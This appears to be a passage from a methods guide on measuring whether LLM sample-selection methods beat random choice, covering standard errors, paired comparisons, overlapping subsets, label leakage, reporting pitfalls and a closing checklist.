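The baseline in step 5 comes from the selector's own pool because a separate run can be misleading. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Their single-run estimates of pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A selector no better than random choice could therefore appear to beat an unlucky run by several points. According to a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point change in pass@1 on the same benchmark takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point change takes about 36.

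### How large the error is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If a selector has accuracy $p$ on M tasks, the standard error, which is the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}.$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way.

| Tasks | Accuracy | Value of one task | Standard error | 95% margin |
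|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 AIME questions | 70% | 3.3 points | 8.4 points | ±16 |
| 100 agent tasks | 20% | 1.0 point | 4.0 points | ±8 |
| 500 software bugs | 75% | 0.2 points | 1.9 points | ±4 |
| 1,140 programming tasks | 40% | 0.1 points | 1.5 points | ±3 |

These margins assume that errors follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that this assumption usually makes error bars much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). Resampling can also be unreliable on small benchmarks. If two selectors happen to agree on all 30 questions in a benchmark, every resampled difference is zero, so the interval has zero width.

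### Why comparing task by task helps

The margins in the table apply to one accuracy figure on its own. A comparison on the same tasks can be much tighter, because a hard task lowers both results and cancels out of the difference. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference between A and B is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{M},$$

so the more A and B succeed on the same tasks, the smaller the error.

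Suppose one selector solves 60 of 100 tasks and another, choosing from the same pools of samples, solves 54. Their results differ on only ten tasks, of which the first solves eight and the second solves two. The standard error of the six-point difference is then 3.1 points, compared with 7.0 points if the selectors had worked on different tasks.

The six-point difference is 1.9 of these standard errors, and under the normal approximation a difference at least this large would happen by chance about 5% of the time. An exact calculation treats the ten disagreements as coin flips, which would split at least as unevenly as eight to two 11% of the time. The evidence for the first selector is therefore weaker than the approximation suggests.

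Comparing a selector with random choice has a further advantage, because the expected score of a random pick is known for each task. If the selector really picks at random, its accuracy varies around pass@1 with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{M} r_t(1-r_t)}.$$

Tasks whose candidates are all right or all wrong add nothing to this sum. If a model always solves 18 of 30 AIME questions, never solves 6, and solves the other 6 half the time, its pass@1 is 70%, but the standard deviation of its score is only 4.1 points, about half of the 8.4 in the table.

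More samples can reduce the error further. A pool of 64 samples can be split into eight pools of 8, and averaging a selector's results over them reduces the effect of chance in each pick. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimated the effect for comparisons between models on the 164 problems of HumanEval. The smallest significant difference was 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and 2 to 4 for a paired comparison that also averaged over many samples.

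The eight results for one task still count as one observation. Treating them as eight separate tasks would make the error look far too small. Drawing more samples per task can't remove the error that comes from having a limited set of tasks, but adding tasks reduces it. If $d_t$ has a variance of 0.15, detecting a real gain with 80% probability takes about 120 tasks for a gain of ten points, 470 for five points and 1,300 for three.

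### Which differences in the entropy-centroid study exceed the noise

Zhao and colleagues used 100 tasks from τ²-Bench (20 airline, 40 retail and 40 telecom). They report pass@1 for each model but not the success rate on each task, so the exact standard deviation of a random pick's score is unknown. But it is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, where $p$ is pass@1, because the sum of the tasks' variances is largest when every task has the same success rate. The table gives this upper limit and each selector's difference from pass@1, in percentage points.

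| Model | Pass@1 | Standard error, at most | Self-certainty | Lowest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | 9.5% | 2.9 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.9% | 4.4 | −7.9 | +9.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 12.2% | 3.3 | −3.2 | +5.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 26.5% | 4.4 | −4.5 | +6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.9% | 5.0 | +2.1 | +10.1 |
| Average | 25.8% | 1.8 | −3.2 | +6.8 |

Most of these differences for individual models could be due to chance. Lowest Centroid's gain exceeds two standard errors only for Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B, and no difference for self-certainty exceeds two standard errors.

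The averages are more informative because each model has its own samples, so the luck in the picks is independent across models. Lowest Centroid's average gain is 3.7 standard errors, which is very unlikely for a selector that picks at random. Self-certainty's average loss is 1.8 standard errors, which is some evidence that it does worse than random choice on these tasks, but chance could still explain it. Lowest Centroid also beat a single greedy run by 4.8 points on average, but the standard error of that difference could be as high as 2.6, so this lead is less certain than the gain over pass@1.

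Some of the losses on larger models are far too big to be due to chance. Choosing by confidence in the last part of the run lowered accuracy by 34 points for MiniMax-M2.5 (about 7 standard errors) and by 18 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next (about 4.5 standard errors).

BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks, enough to distinguish smaller differences from noise. Selecting by self-certainty raised Qwen3-14B's score by 6.3 points and lowered Ministral-3-14B's by 4.9, and each change is about four standard errors. Self-certainty therefore helps one model and harms the other, which their average change of close to zero hides.

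These calculations test whether a selector beat random choice on these 100 tasks. To estimate its gain on other customer-service tasks, you would need the task-by-task results and the resampling in step 7.

### Repeated draws from one pool

Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of samples by drawing many random subsets from one stored pool, then shade a band to show how much the results vary. The band becomes too narrow as the subsets approach the size of the pool, because they share more of their samples. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that two random subsets of size $K$ from a pool of $N$ share $K^2/N$ samples on average.

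We can calculate the effect on the band in the simple case where a selector returns the highest-scoring sample and the score is unrelated to correctness. If $f = K/N$, two subsets have the same highest-scoring sample with probability of about $f/(2-f)$, and when they do, the second subset adds no variation. The last column compares the band's width with what it would be if every subset consisted of new samples.

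| Subset drawn from a pool of 64 | Samples shared by two subsets | Chance that a subset contains the top-scoring sample | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 97% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 93% |
| 32 | 16 | 50% | 82% |
| 48 | 36 | 75% | 63% |
| 64 | 64 | 100% | 0% |

At 64 samples, the band disappears no matter how many subsets the researchers draw. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) describes the same problem for a method that estimates top-score selection from subsets. The method's estimates become less accurate as the subsets approach the size of the pool, and can fail when they equal it.

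A larger stored pool solves this part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues drew 256 samples at a time from 1,024, so the band would keep about 93% of its proper width in the simple case. But even a perfectly calculated band of this kind covers only the random variation from sampling, not the variation between tasks, so the test resamples tasks instead of samples.

### Labels that enter through the back door

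A selector that uses no labels when it chooses can still depend on them if someone used labels to set it up. This is legitimate if the labels came from other tasks and the report mentions them, but it is a problem if they came from the tasks in the final comparison.

A selector can look better than it is if a developer tunes its settings, such as the exponent in Kang and colleagues' rank-weighted vote, on the same tasks used to measure its accuracy. If the developer tries five equally good exponents and each result has an independent standard error of two points, the best result will overstate accuracy by about 2.3 points. Exponents tested on the same samples make similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it can still exceed the gain from rank weighting, which tends to be less than a point. Choosing the exponent on one set of tasks and measuring its accuracy on another avoids this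 bias.

Zhou and colleagues followed good practice by setting each model's confidence threshold on a separate mathematics contest, BRUMO 2025, and keeping it fixed on the three test benchmarks. The thresholds ranged from 10.0 to 19.0 across the five models, so each new model needs its own calibration. A threshold that keeps only the top tenth of scores needs no labels, so a developer may compute it on the test tasks themselves.

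In their AUROC analysis, Zhou and colleagues dropped samples without a final answer unless the grader had marked them correct. A deployed selector couldn't apply this rule because it has no grades. The rule removed at most 2.9% of the samples, which is acceptable for studying a score, but a test of a selector should use a filter that works without grades. Their voting experiments did this by counting only samples with a valid answer.

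Researchers may also choose tasks by outcome, as Panchal did by keeping only coding tasks with both passing and failing runs. If such tasks make up 30% of a developer's work, the judge's 19-point gain over random choice falls to about six points when averaged over all of that work.

Labels can also influence the wording of a prompt. Panchal compared two prompts for multiple-choice questions on 1,903 labelled validation questions, and one scored 74.4% while the other scored 57.0%. Choosing the better prompt this way is fine because the validation questions were separate from the test. It would not be fine to try several judge prompts on the test tasks and report the best.

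### Reporting errors that flatter a selector

A pooled AUROC can make a score look more useful for selection than it is, so a report should give the within-question figure.

A selector that drops samples without an answer can beat random choice from the full pool even if it picks at random from the rest. Suppose a fifth of the samples for every task have no answer and half of all samples are correct. A random pick from the samples with an answer is then right 62.5% of the time, 12.5 points above pass@1. The filter is useful and needs no labels, but the random baseline should use it too. A pool in which no sample has an answer must count as a failure. Gwak and Ritter avoid the problem by running all selectors on identical pools and counting missing and truncated answers as wrong.

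Comparing a selector only with greedy decoding can have a similar effect. For QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, even random choice would appear to gain almost 12 points over greedy decoding.

Two methods that draw the same number of samples can use very different numbers of tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, Adaptive-Consistency, which stops sampling once the answers agree, drew an average of 26 samples per question. A plain majority vote drew 32 but used only about a third as many tokens. The adaptive method probably drew most of its samples on hard questions, where each sample is long. A fair comparison counts every token, including those in abandoned samples and calls to a judge, and allows a majority vote the same number of tokens wherever voting is possible.

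### Checklist

- Did all selectors choose from the same saved pools, with the same filter?
- Does the report give random choice and pass@N for those pools?
- How many tasks are there, and how many would have to change to erase the gain?
- Does the interval come from resampling tasks?
- Is the largest N at most a quarter of the stored pool?
- Which settings, thresholds and prompts depended on labels, and from which tasks?
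- Do missing answers count as failures?
- What would a plain vote or a single run achieve for the same number of tokens?
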